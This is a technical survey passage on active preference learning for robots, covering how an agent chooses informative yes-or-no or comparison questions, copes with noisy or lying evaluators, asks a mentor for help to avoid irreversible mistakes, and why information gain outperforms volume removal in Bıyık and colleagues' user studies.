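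max_*Q* [*I*(*Q*) − *c*(*Q*)] < 0

The proof relies on diminishing returns. Each question in a list fixed in advance adds, on average, no more information than it would if the robot asked it now. So if the information from even the best question is worth less now than what the robot loses by asking it, any such list must lose overall.

For the sixteen speed limits, each even split gives the robot exactly one bit of information until it knows the answer. The robot should ask all four questions if the penalty for each is 0.9 bits, and none if it is 1.1 bits.

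The rule can make the robot stop too early if it chooses each question based on earlier answers. In the dishwasher example, the first question provides 0.34 bits. If the penalty for each question is 0.4 bits, a robot following the rule would not start. But a robot that kept asking until it identified the unsafe dish would gain four bits for an average total penalty of 3.4. It would ask later questions only after "safe" answers had shortened the list, which would make those questions more informative than the first.

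Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule on four simulated tasks, with 100 simulated users and a cost that favoured comparisons differing mainly in one feature. The robot stopped asking close to the point where information minus cost was highest. However, the score counted bits of information about the reward function, some of which may not affect what the robot does. Scoring questions by the value of information instead would fix this, but the diminishing returns would disappear. In Russo and Van Roy's two-action example, a single trial has no value but several together do, so a robot that stopped whenever the next answer had no value would never ask a question.

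### Asking for help when a mistake can't be undone

All these methods assume that later successes can make up for a bad action. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider mistakes that no later success can make up for. An agent that tries an unknown action may discover that it leads to disaster when it is too late to use that information.

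The agent can ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current situation. It aims to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. An agent that is 99.9% safe on each trip has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips safely.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that an agent that asks for help in a shrinking fraction of situations is, in some cases, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and lets the right action in each be independent of the others. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses eventually add up to near-certain disaster. The same problem arises when every possible policy is treated as a candidate, but the stakes here are much higher.

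The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known and sufficiently limited family, and if advice carries over between similar situations. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give an improved version of the method and extend it to agents whose actions permanently change what happens next. It works as follows:

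1. Use the candidate policies, weighted by how well they match the mentor's past answers, to propose an action.
2. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the agent asked for help because it was on unfamiliar ground and the mentor took that action.
3. If even that situation is more than a distance ε away, ask the mentor and copy the answer.
4. Otherwise, take the proposed action. At random times, also check what the mentor would have done and update the weights.

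The candidate policies limit the number of mistakes, much as in the halving argument, and the similarity check limits the harm from each mistake. If the check allows advice only from situations within distance *ε*, and advice from distance *x* adds at most *Lx* to the risk, then the total added risk is at most *Lε* times the number of mistakes.

Suppose one measurement describes each situation and the agent acts a million times. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the agent asks about 32,000 times and makes about 32 mistakes. Each mistake is within 0.001 of a situation where the mentor took the same action, so the total added risk is about 0.03. Over *T* steps with *n* measurements, both the number of questions and the total reward lost compared with the mentor grow in proportion to

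*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2))

The fraction of steps on which the agent needs help therefore approaches zero, but very slowly if *n* is large. With ten measurements, the same formula gives about 530,000 questions in a million steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs to observe each situation fully and measure similarity perfectly, and it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor.

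Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor and can either follow an existing policy or do nothing. Doing nothing is always safe but teaches the agent nothing. Following the policy can earn a limited reward or cause unlimited harm. They prove that an agent can have an infinite expected loss if it always acts on its first step without checking how unfamiliar the situation is. But no method, however cautious, can guarantee that the average loss will fall to zero if every situation is very unfamiliar.

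Liaw and Plaut's agent acts only within a trusted region around situations where the policy is known to work, and it stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows harm. Its average loss approaches zero if situations keep coming from a fixed distribution and similar situations have similar results. For a robot that handles fragile plates and has no one to ask, this favours starting at speed 1 and speeding up in small steps over starting at speed 9.

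## Random mistakes in the answers

If the owner misjudges one trip in ten, perhaps because a passing lorry drowns out the rattle of the plates, their *error rate* (the probability that an answer is wrong) is 10%. For now, we assume that the rate is the same for every question and that mistakes are independent, so if the robot repeats a trip, the owner has a 90% chance of being right regardless of their earlier answer. Mistakes that cluster on hard questions, or that recur when a question is repeated, need different remedies.

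### One wrong answer removes the right policy

A robot that deletes every candidate contradicted by an answer will delete the right one at the first mistake. With a 10% error rate, the right candidate survives four answers with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, and ten answers with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A robot that searches 1,024 candidates with ten even splits will therefore choose the wrong policy about two times in three.

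The robot also can't tell that an answer was wrong. Suppose the true limit is 11 and the owner wrongly refuses speed 9. The robot keeps limits 1 to 8 and tries speeds 5, 7 and 8. The owner correctly accepts all three, and the robot settles on limit 8. No answer contradicts another, because a search that halves its list every time never asks a question whose answer it could check against earlier ones. With a wrong answer, the halving algorithm loses its guarantee, because its proof relies on the right policy never leaving the list.

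### What an unreliable answer is worth

Let α be the error rate. When the agent asks a question that splits the candidates evenly, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. If the agent already knew the right policy, it still couldn't predict the evaluator's mistakes, and H(α) bits of uncertainty would remain. Only the difference is information about the policy:

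1 − H(α) = 1 + α log₂ α + (1 − α) log₂(1 − α)

Finding one of *N* equally likely candidates takes log₂ *N* bits, so the agent needs at least about log₂ *N* / (1 − H(α)) answers on average. For 1,024 candidates, this gives:

| Error rate | Information in an even split | Fewest answers | Chance that the right candidate survives ten answers under strict elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 10 | 100% |
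| 10% | 0.531 bits | 19 | 35% |
| 20% | 0.278 bits | 36 | 11% |
| 30% | 0.119 bits | 84 | 3% |
| 40% | 0.029 bits | 344 | 0.6% |

These minimums apply to an agent that almost always finds the right policy. An agent that may fail with probability δ can reduce the number of answers it needs by about a fraction δ, for example by sometimes guessing the policy without asking any questions.

Random errors remove a larger share of the information from uneven questions than from even ones. If a fraction *p* of the candidates predict yes and each answer is wrong with probability α, the answer carries H(*p*(1 − α) + (1 − *p*)α) − H(α) bits, where H is the binary entropy. With a 10% error rate, an even split loses 47% of its information and a 99/1 split loses 69%. The 99/1 split loses more because almost all of its value comes from the rare surprising answer, and at this error rate more than nine out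 of ten surprising answers are mistakes.

An even split is still the best choice for an agent that plans many questions ahead. *Twenty Questions with Noise* (Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman, 2012) proves this for an agent that is searching for a point in a continuous space and can ask whether the point lies in any region it chooses. No question can reduce the expected uncertainty by more than 1 − H(α) bits, and an even split achieves that reduction every time, so planning ahead cannot improve on it.

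The best split is uneven if the evaluator makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose the owner never objects to an acceptable speed but fails to notice half of the trips that are too fast. The robot should then choose a speed with a 40% chance of being too fast, according to the formula of Jedynak and colleagues. This gives only slightly more information per answer than an even split, 0.322 bits instead of 0.311.

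### Asking again and taking the majority

The simplest fix is to ask each question several times and accept the majority answer. With a 10% error rate, the majority of three answers is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%. Finding one of sixteen speed limits takes four questions. The robot succeeds 89% of the time if it asks each question three times, compared with 66% if it asks each once.

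Longer searches need more repeats per question, because the majority answer to every question has to be right. With 1,024 candidates and ten questions, asking each question three times gives only a 75% chance of success. Asking each one nine times raises the chance to 99% but can take up to 90 answers.

The robot needs fewer answers if it stops repeating a question as soon as one side is far enough ahead. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) analyses a rule that updates the probability of "yes" after each answer and stops when it is close enough to 0 or 1. Only the lead matters, so five answers to two count the same as three to none. With a 10% error rate, a lead of three gives odds of 729 to 1 that the majority is right, and takes 3.7 answers on average to reach. Ten questions then take about 37 answers, and the robot finds the right candidate 98.6% of the time.

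Repeating a question also works when the robot doesn't know the error rate. Nowak describes a version in which the robot calculates a margin of uncertainty around the share of yes answers. If the margin includes one half, the robot keeps asking until it has doubled the total number of answers, then checks again.

Another advantage is that repetition can be added to almost any procedure. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) uses it in an algorithm that searches for the minimum of a function by comparing pairs of points. The algorithm makes at most a fixed number *k* of comparisons, even if some of the replies are wrong. To get all of them right with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to repeat each one a number of times proportional to

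log(*k*/δ) / (1/2 − α)²

A binary search asks about log₂ *N* questions, so the total including repeats grows like log *N* × log(log *N*). The second factor grows very slowly, but it is wasteful because the robot repeats every question equally often, including early ones whose answers it could have checked with later questions.

### Lowering weights instead of deleting candidates

The other repair is to keep every candidate and reduce the weight of those that an answer contradicts. Nowak, in *Noisy Generalized Binary Search*, gives all candidates equal weight at first and updates them after each answer as follows:

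- Multiply the weight of each candidate that predicted the answer by 1 − β.
- Multiply the weight of every other candidate by β.
- Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The constant β is between 0 and 1/2 and acts as an assumed error rate. Setting it to 0 would bring back strict elimination. The learner next asks the question that splits the weight most evenly.

Suppose the robot uses β = 0.2 on the sixteen speed limits, each with a starting weight of 1/16, or 6.25%. The owner refuses speed 9. This is the correct answer under limits 1 to 8, so each of their weights becomes 6.25% × 0.8 = 5%. Each of the other eight becomes 6.25% × 0.2 = 1.25%. These weights add up to 50%, so the robot doubles them all. Limits 1 to 8 now have 10% each and limits 9 to 16 have 2.5% each.

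If the true limit is 11, that refusal was a mistake. The table shows how the robot recovers when the owner's next three answers are correct:

| Trip | Speed tried | Owner's answer | Limits 1 to 5 | Limits 6 and 7 | Limit 8 | Limits 9 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 31% | 12.5% | 6% | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | not acceptable (wrong) | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 6 | acceptable | 20% | 32% | 16% | 32% |
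| 3 | 8 | acceptable | 8% | 13% | 26% | 52% |
| 4 | 9 | acceptable | 3% | 5% | 10% | 82% |

The robot returns to speed 9 on the fourth trip because that speed now splits the weight most evenly. The new answer exactly cancels the old one, since each limit agrees with one of the two and disagrees with the other. The robot repeats a question only when the other answers have made the first one doubtful, and the rule has no separate instruction for doing so. With strict elimination, the robot would have tried speeds 9, 5, 7 and 8 on the four trips and settled on the wrong limit.

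### How large the assumed error rate must be

Nowak's guarantee requires β to be larger than the true error rate α. To see why, take a question on which a wrong candidate disagrees with the right one. A correct answer multiplies the wrong candidate's weight, relative to the right one's, by β/(1 − β). A wrong answer multiplies it by (1 − β)/β. The average multiplier is

(1 − α) β/(1 − β) + α (1 − β)/β

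With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, this is 0.625, so the wrong candidate becomes less likely on average relative to the correct one. With β = 0.1 it is exactly 1, and with β = 0.05 it is 1.95. If the robot assumes the owner makes fewer mistakes than they do, it adjusts so much after each mistake that the rare mistakes outweigh the many correct answers in the average.

The condition is slightly stricter than necessary in practice. Setting β equal to α is Bayes' rule, which makes each weight the exact probability that the candidate is right. The average multiplier is then 1 only because of rare runs of wrong answers, and a wrong candidate usually still loses weight. Melo and Lopes set β equal to α in their driving and trap tasks, and their agents learned quickly. But an agent rarely knows the true error rate, and assuming a rate somewhat too high is safer than assuming one too low.

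### Choosing between neighbouring questions at random

Splitting the weight evenly becomes difficult when one candidate has most of it. Suppose limit 11 has 90% of the weight, the lower limits share 5% and the higher ones share 5%. The prediction for speed 11 is then 95% "acceptable", and the prediction for speed 12 is 95% "not acceptable". No speed splits the weight almost evenly, and Nowak notes that learning could then become very slow.

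Nowak's solution is to find two neighbouring questions with strongly opposed predictions and choose between them by tossing a coin. The robot tries speed 11 half the time and speed 12 the other half. An acceptance at 11 counts against limits below 11, and a refusal at 12 counts against limits of 12 or more. If the robot tried only speed 11, no number of acceptances would help it decide between limit 11 and limit 12.

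With this change, the probability that the heaviest candidate is wrong after *n* answers is at most

*N*(1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ = (1 − μ) × min{1/4, (1 − *c*\*)/2}

Here μ is the average multiplier calculated above, and *c*\* is the coherence parameter, which is 0 for speed limits. The result also requires the problem to be 1-neighbourly (not counting exact opposites), as it is for speed limits.

The chance of error thus falls exponentially, and the number of answers needed grows with log(*N*/δ), without the extra factor from repetition. However, the bound's constants are poor, so it is too loose to predict how many answers a short list needs. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, λ is about 0.094, and the bound guarantees 99% success on 1,024 speed limits only after 118 answers. Repeating each question until one side leads by three takes about 37 answers and succeeds almost as often.

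*Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri, 2013) shows that Nowak's way of choosing questions can also be improved. It divides the search into two phases, finding a likely candidate and then confirming it. Questions that split the candidates evenly suit the first phase. In the second, the best question separates the favourite from all the others, because each correct answer then multiplies the favourite's odds by (1 − α)/α, where α is the error rate. With 10% errors, that is a factor of nine. The paper's rule scores a question by how much each candidate's predicted answers differ from the combined predictions of the others, so it moves from one phase to the other automatically. In simulations with two to ten candidates and 20% errors, it needed fewer answers than Nowak's method.

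### How few answers are enough

Horstein proposed reweighting in 1963 as a way to send a message over an unreliable channel. The receiver tells the sender what has arrived so far, and each new signal indicates which side of the receiver's current midpoint the message is on. The sender corresponds to the evaluator, and the message to the unknown limit.

Burnashev and Zigangirov (1974), in *An Interval Estimation Problem for Controlled Observations*, gave the first rigorous analysis of a similar method. With *N* equally likely limits and a failure probability of δ, their method needs on average at most

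(log₂ *N* + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − α)/α)) / (1 − H(α))

answers. For 1,024 limits, 10% errors and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 37, the same as repeating each question until one side leads by three. The advantage of reweighting shows in longer searches. With 2³⁰ limits, or about a billion, the formula gives 75 answers. Repetition would need a lead of four votes on each of thirty questions to be as reliable, which takes about 150 answers on average.

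Researchers took much longer to establish exactly how many answers are necessary. Ben-Or and Hassidim published essentially the same algorithm in 2008, apparently without knowing of the earlier Russian work. In *Noisy searching* (2021), Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański found two flaws in Ben-Or and Hassidim's proof. The more serious flaw is that the proof selects answers by the position of the question and treats them as independent, although each position depends on earlier answers. They repaired the result and added a bound on the number of answers in the worst case, whereas most earlier bounds covered only the average.

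Gu and Xu then proved upper and lower bounds that match for long lists. The average number of answers needed is close to

(1 − δ) log₂ *N* / (1 − H(α)) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2α) log₂((1 − α)/α))

The first term is the number of questions needed to find the limit, and the second is the number needed to confirm it. The 2 is there because the limit has to be checked from both sides, as Nowak's coin toss does. For 1,024 limits, 10% errors and a 1% chance of failure, the terms come to about 19 and 5 questions. These figures leave out smaller terms that may still matter for a list of that length.

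| Method for 1,024 speed limits, 10% errors | Answers | Chance of finding the right limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict elimination | 10 | 35% |
| Majority of three | up to 30 | 75% |
| Majority of nine | up to 90 | 99% |
| Repeating until one side leads by three | about 37 on average | 98.6% |
| Burnashev and Zigangirov's reweighting | at most 37 on average | 99% |
| Gu and Xu's estimate of the minimum | about 24 on average | 99% |

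All these results assume a fixed error rate. Karp and Kleinberg (2007), in *Noisy binary search and its applications*, let it vary with the question. They represent the questions as a row of biased coins, ordered so that each is at least as likely to land heads as the one before. The task is to find where the probability of heads crosses a target, such as one half. Coins near that point can be almost impossible to tell apart, so the algorithm only has to find a place where the probability is within some tolerance of the target. Their two algorithms need a number of tosses proportional to log *N*, which avoids the extra factor that comes from repeating questions.

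In practice, both algorithms do worse than repetition. Gretta and Price (2023) estimate in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* that the better one would need fewer tosses only if the number of coins had about a hundred billion digits. Their own algorithm uses most of its tosses for ordinary reweighting. It then takes a few evenly spaced entries from the ordered list of places where it tossed coins, and runs a slower, more careful search among those. This works because the reweighting stage almost certainly made some of its tosses in the right area, even if its final estimate is wrong.

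The main term in Gretta and Price's bound, log₂ *N* divided by the most information a single toss can provide, is the best possible. In their experiments, the algorithm beat repetition for lists of 1,000 coins or more, and for a billion coins repetition needed 2.3 times as many tosses. In October 2026, *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* used the bound to find the median of an unknown quantity by asking only whether each new measurement fell below a chosen threshold.

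### When answers are barely better than chance

When the error rate α is close to one half, each answer to an even split gives approximately 2.9(1/2 − α)² bits of information. Halving the evaluator's margin over chance therefore makes the search about four times as long. For 1,024 candidates, the minimum rises from 344 answers at a 40% error rate to about 1,400 at 45% and 35,000 at 49%. The minimum grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling that number adds only a tenth to each figure.

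The number of answers needed no longer grows logarithmically if the error rate approaches one half as the search narrows. Suppose the speed limit can be any number between 0 and 1, and the owner's margin over chance equals the distance between the speed tried and the limit. At a distance of 0.1, the owner is wrong 40% of the time and an answer carries at most 0.029 bits of information, while at 0.05 the error rate is 45% and the maximum is 0.007 bits. Each halving of the distance takes about four times as many answers as the one before, so finding the limit to within *d* takes a number of answers proportional to 1/*d*².

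Nowak notes that no search strategy can keep its exponential advantage under such conditions, although choosing questions still helps. If the robot tried speeds at random, the fraction of trips close enough to the limit to be useful would be proportional to *d*, so it would need about 1/*d*³ answers. Making the result ten times as precise would take 1,000 times as many answers with random questions and 100 times as many with chosen ones. If the error rate were fixed at 10%, the same improvement would take only six or seven more answers with chosen questions.

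### A fixed number of lies

If any answer might be wrong, an agent can never be completely certain of its result unless the total number of wrong answers has a known limit, as in the *Rényi–Ulam game*. In this game, one player thinks of something, the other asks yes-or-no questions, and up to *e* of the *n* answers may be false. The questioner doesn't know which answers are false, and the other player can choose the worst moments to lie.

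The minimum number of questions comes from counting sequences of answers, as it does when every answer is true. With no lies, each candidate needs one sequence of its own. With up to *e* lies, it needs every sequence that differs from the true one in at most *e* places. There are only 2ⁿ sequences in all, so

*N* × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *e*)] ≤ 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* answers are false. For sixteen candidates and one possible lie, *n* must be at least 7, since 16 × (1 + 7) = 2⁷. For a million candidates it must be at least 25, compared with twenty when every answer is true. Asking each question twice, and a third time if the answers differ, would take up to 9 and 41 questions.

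The agent can choose its questions using *Berlekamp's volume*. A candidate's volume is the number of ways the remaining answers could be right or wrong if that candidate is correct and at most *e* answers are wrong in total. If *r* questions remain and the candidate has already contradicted *m* answers, its volume is C(*r*, 0) + … + C(*r*, *e* − *m*), or zero if *m* is greater than *e*. The candidates' total volume after "yes" and their total volume after "no" always add up to the total before the question, so the agent picks the question that divides this total most evenly.

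Suppose the robot has seven trips to find which of the sixteen limits is correct, and the owner may give one false answer. Each limit starts with a volume of 8, for a total of 128. If the owner refuses speed 9, limits 1 to 8 each have a volume of 7 and limits 9 to 16 each have a volume of 1, for a total of 64. The robot next tries speed 6, as it did with Nowak's weights, which divides the 64 into 31 and 33. The five remaining trips can distinguish at most 32 answer sequences, so a volume of 33 is too large and the robot needs at least eight trips to be sure of finding the limit. A questioner who could ask about any group of limits could divide the 64 exactly in half.

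*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* uses Berlekamp's volume to adapt simulated robots to a person's goal. The method, ANOLE, starts with a policy already trained on many related tasks, such as running in different directions. Each candidate is a setting of that policy for one possible task. A separate model predicts which of two movements better suits each candidate's task, and the agent asks the person to compare the pair that would divide the volume most evenly. After ten answers, it chooses the candidate that contradicts the fewest of them.

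In six sets of tasks, the simulated evaluator gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, and ANOLE allowed for two wrong answers in ten. It did much better than a version that ruled out any candidate that contradicted even one answer. The two did equally well when all the answers were correct. Because the errors were independent, about a third of runs had three or more wrong answers in ten, which is more than ANOLE allowed for. ANOLE can still choose well in those runs, since the right candidate may still contradict the fewest answers.

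A human participant also answered ANOLE's questions on three of the tasks and got 6.2% of them wrong. The participant knew the goal and saw the movements as simplified two-dimensional paths, so people who judge real behaviour against their own wishes may make more mistakes. Even at an error rate of 6.2%, strict elimination would lose the right candidate in 47% of ten-question searches.

### Votes for and against one action

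When a person judges the same action several times, the agent has to combine their yes and no votes. The *policy shaping* method of Griffith et al. does this with a number *C*, the probability that a vote is correct. If Δ is the number of "right" votes minus the number of "wrong" votes, the probability that the action is right is

*C*^Δ / (*C*^Δ + (1 − *C*)^Δ)

The formula is Bayes' rule, with right and wrong equally likely before any votes. If *C* is 0.9, one "right" vote gives a probability of 90%, and a lead of two "right" votes gives 98.8%. One vote each way gives 50%, the same as no votes.

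If only one action in the situation is right, votes about the other actions matter too. The probability that action *a* is right is then proportional to

*C*^(Δ_*a*) × (1 − *C*)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

Suppose the robot can dry the wet glasses, leave them, or stack them, and *C* is 0.8. Drying has one "right" vote, leaving has one "wrong" vote, and stacking has none. The probabilities are 76% for drying, 5% for leaving and 19% for stacking. Nowak's update with β = 0.2 would give the same result if a "right" vote counted for that action and against the others, and a "wrong" vote did the reverse.

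Griffith et al. designed the method for agents that also learn from rewards in their environment. Such an agent estimates from those rewards the probability that each action is best. It multiplies this estimate by the probability from the votes and rescales the results, so a few unreliable votes can't override strong evidence from experience.

Griffith et al. tested policy shaping on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher. The scores below show how much each method improved on learning without feedback during 300 games, as a share of the possible improvement. *Action biasing*, one of the best earlier methods, treats votes as rewards and uses them to influence the agent's choices.

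| Teacher | Policy shaping: Pac-Man | Action biasing: Pac-Man | Policy shaping: Frogger | Action biasing: Frogger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every action, always correct | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Judges every action, 55% correct | −0.01 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Judges half the actions, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Judges a tenth of the actions, always correct | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

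When the teacher was wrong 45% of the time, policy shaping did about as well as learning without feedback, whereas action biasing did considerably worse in Pac-Man. However, policy shaping was given the true value of *C*, which was an advantage. Action biasing used settings from the case with perfect feedback, and Griffith et al. acknowledge that other settings might have worked better with an unreliable teacher.

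The formula also treats each situation separately, so the robot learns nothing about wet plates from a vote about wet glasses. This is a serious limitation when the agent almost never meets exactly the same situation twice. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, replaces the separate vote counts with a neural network that learns from votes across situations. The network treats the votes as evidence of a hidden fact, which is whether the action is really right. In simulations, this method did at least as well on average as the methods they compared it with.

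## Why questions that split the candidates evenly can be hard for people to answer

Suppose the household robot can reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second and has no idea which speed its owner prefers. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, it asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better. This question divides the candidates exactly in half, because an owner whose ideal speed is below 5 should choose 4.9 and any other owner should choose 5.1. If answers were always right, no first question could be better. But hardly anyone could tell the two movements apart, so the owner's answer would be little better than a random guess.

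If the owner made mistakes at the same rate on every question, the robot could ignore this problem and keep choosing questions that split the candidates evenly. When the error rate depends on the question, the robot also has to consider how accurately the owner can answer each one.

### Choices that become random as the options become equal

The usual model of such choices, which Bıyık and colleagues also used, ties the error rate to the difference in reward. Let *D* be the reward of the first option minus the reward of the second, according to the owner's own preferences. The owner chooses the first option with probability

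P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*D*))

For two options, this is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Multiplying *D* by a constant β makes the choices sharper or more random, and the examples below use β = 1. The last column of the table gives the information in an even split if every candidate implies the same gap.

| Gap in reward | Chance of choosing the worse option | Information in an even split |
|---|---|---|
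| 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.04 bits |
| 1 | 27% | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 5% | 0.72 bits |
| 4 | 2% | 0.87 bits |

Suppose a movement loses one point of reward for each metre per second between its speed and the owner's ideal. The rewards for speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 then differ by at most 0.2 points, and most owners would choose the worse speed 45% of the time. Speeds of 2 and 8 have the same midpoint, so they divide the candidates just as evenly, but an owner whose ideal speed is 1 would see a difference of 6 points and choose wrongly once in 400 times.

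### Why two identical options maximise volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose questions by *volume removal*. After each answer, the robot multiplies the weight of each candidate reward function by the probability of that answer under that candidate, as it would to allow for random mistakes. The weights total 1 before the answer, and the volume removed is how much that total falls before the robot rescales the weights. The robot asks the question that it expects to remove the most volume.

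Let *p_h* be the probability that an owner with candidate *h*'s preferences would choose the first option, and let *p* be the weighted average of *p_h* over all the candidates. If the owner chooses the first option, the total weight falls from 1 to *p*, so the answer removes 1 − *p*. If the owner chooses the second, it removes *p*. The expected volume removed is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

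This is the measure that Dasgupta used for reliable answers, and it reaches its maximum of 1/2 when *p* is 1/2.

If the two options are identical, every candidate gives *p_h* = 1/2, so *p* is 1/2 and the expected volume removed reaches its maximum. Yet the robot learns nothing, because the answer halves every weight and rescaling restores the original weights. Bıyık and colleagues prove that with any number of options *K*, the expected volume removed can't exceed 1 − 1/*K*, and *K* identical options always reach that limit.

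Volume removal goes wrong because it counts the weight that all the candidates lose, including the right one, but the robot learns only when some candidates lose a larger share of their weight than others. The problem doesn't arise when answers are reliable, because each candidate then keeps either all of its weight or none.

Sadigh and colleagues nevertheless found that, in a driving simulation, the method learned faster than methods that didn't select their questions. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, attributes this success to imperfect searching. A program that looks for the best pair of movements often stops at a local optimum, which is better than any similar pair but not the best overall. Comparing such a pair may give the robot much more information than comparing two identical movements, so a more thorough search could slow the robot's learning.

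### The agent's uncertainty minus the evaluator's

Information gain avoids this failure. Write H(*h*) for the agent's uncertainty about the right candidate and H(*q*) for its uncertainty about the answer. The uncertainty about both together is the same whichever comes first:

H(*h*) + E[H(*q* | *h*)] = H(*q*) + E[H(*h* | *q*)]

Rearranging gives

H(*h*) − E[H(*h* | *q*)] = H(*q*) − E[H(*q* | *h*)]

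The left side is the information gain, or how much the agent expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the candidates. The right side is the agent's uncertainty about the answer minus the evaluator's own expected uncertainty, which is how unpredictable the answer would still be to someone who knew exactly what the evaluator wanted. For two options, the right side is H(*p*) minus the weighted average of H(*p_h*). With an even split and a constant error rate α, this reduces to the earlier formula, 1 − H(α).

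For the plate-reaching robot, with every ideal speed from 0 to 10 equally likely, five possible questions compare as follows:

| Speeds offered | Expected volume removed | Agent's uncertainty | Owner's expected uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 4 and 6 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.58 bits | 0.42 bits |
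| 2 and 8 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.24 bits | 0.76 bits |
| 0 and 4 | 0.33 | 0.74 bits | 0.30 bits | 0.44 bits |

Volume removal gives the first four questions the same score, although the fourth yields about a hundred times as much information as the second. The last question splits the candidates 80/20 but still yields more information than two of the even splits that look useful, because most owners would find it easy to answer.

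The same trade-off appears with fixed error rates. If people get an even split wrong 40% of the time, the answer carries 0.03 bits. If they get an 80/20 split wrong 5% of the time, the more likely answer has a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77%, so the agent's uncertainty about the answer is 0.78 bits. Subtracting the evaluator's uncertainty of 0.29 bits leaves 0.49 bits of information. The uneven question is about seventeen times as informative, but volume removal would score the even one higher, at 0.50 to 0.35.

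An easy question isn't always useful, though. Any owner can say whether a plate should arrive whole or broken, but the robot's candidate policies already agree on that, so the answer rules none of them out. Some developers of language models select pairs with a large gap in quality, which helps narrow the list only if the candidates disagree about which option is better.

Questions that are both easy and informative also become scarce as the search narrows. Suppose the robot knows the ideal speed is between 4.5 and 5.5. In any pair that still splits the candidates evenly, the two options' scores differ by at most one point for each candidate. Even the extreme choice between 0 and 10 yields only 0.06 bits of information, since an owner who wants about 5 dislikes both almost equally.

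### The simulations and user studies of 2019 and 2020

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in 2019 on four simulated tasks: a simple mathematical system, a car on a road, a robot that tosses an object into a basket, and a robot arm that reaches past an obstacle. They ran each task with 100 simulated users, each with a randomly drawn reward function. The robot picked each question from 500,000 pairs of movements. In all four tasks, it learned the reward function faster with information gain.

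The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers when the robot used information gain, especially to the early questions, but their error rate was only slightly lower than with random questions. Much of the benefit over random questions must therefore come from what the robot learns from correct answers, and less of it from users making fewer mistakes.

The researchers then tested the criteria on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about the simulated car and the tossing robot, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. In each task, a participant answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each criterion, without knowing which criterion had chosen each question. After every question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose, and said whether they could tell the options apart.

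Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier than the volume-removal questions in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also saw significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart. At the end of those tasks, they compared two movements, each based on what the robot had learned from one set of questions, and tended to prefer the one based on information gain. The study confirms that volume removal produces questions that people struggle with. It didn't include random questions, so it doesn't show how much information gain helps people compared with random selection.

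In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) added a study in which 15 people trained the arm with one demonstration and 15 volume-removal questions. One participant complained that the questions were tricky to understand. Several disliked waiting about 45 seconds for the robot to prepare each one.

In 2019, the researchers had also claimed that asking the most informative question each time comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. They corrected this in the 2020 paper, acknowledging that information gain has no such guarantee when each question depends on earlier answers. Volume removal does have one, but it applies to the total weight before rescaling. Two identical options reduce that total as fast as any question can, so we can infer little from the guarantee about how much the robot learns.

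### Letting the evaluator answer "about equal"

Someone who sees no difference between two options has to guess unless they are allowed to say so. To include an "about equal" answer, Bıyık and colleagues added a minimum perceivable difference, δ, to the choice model:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − *D*))

P(second) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + *D*))

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(first) × P(second)

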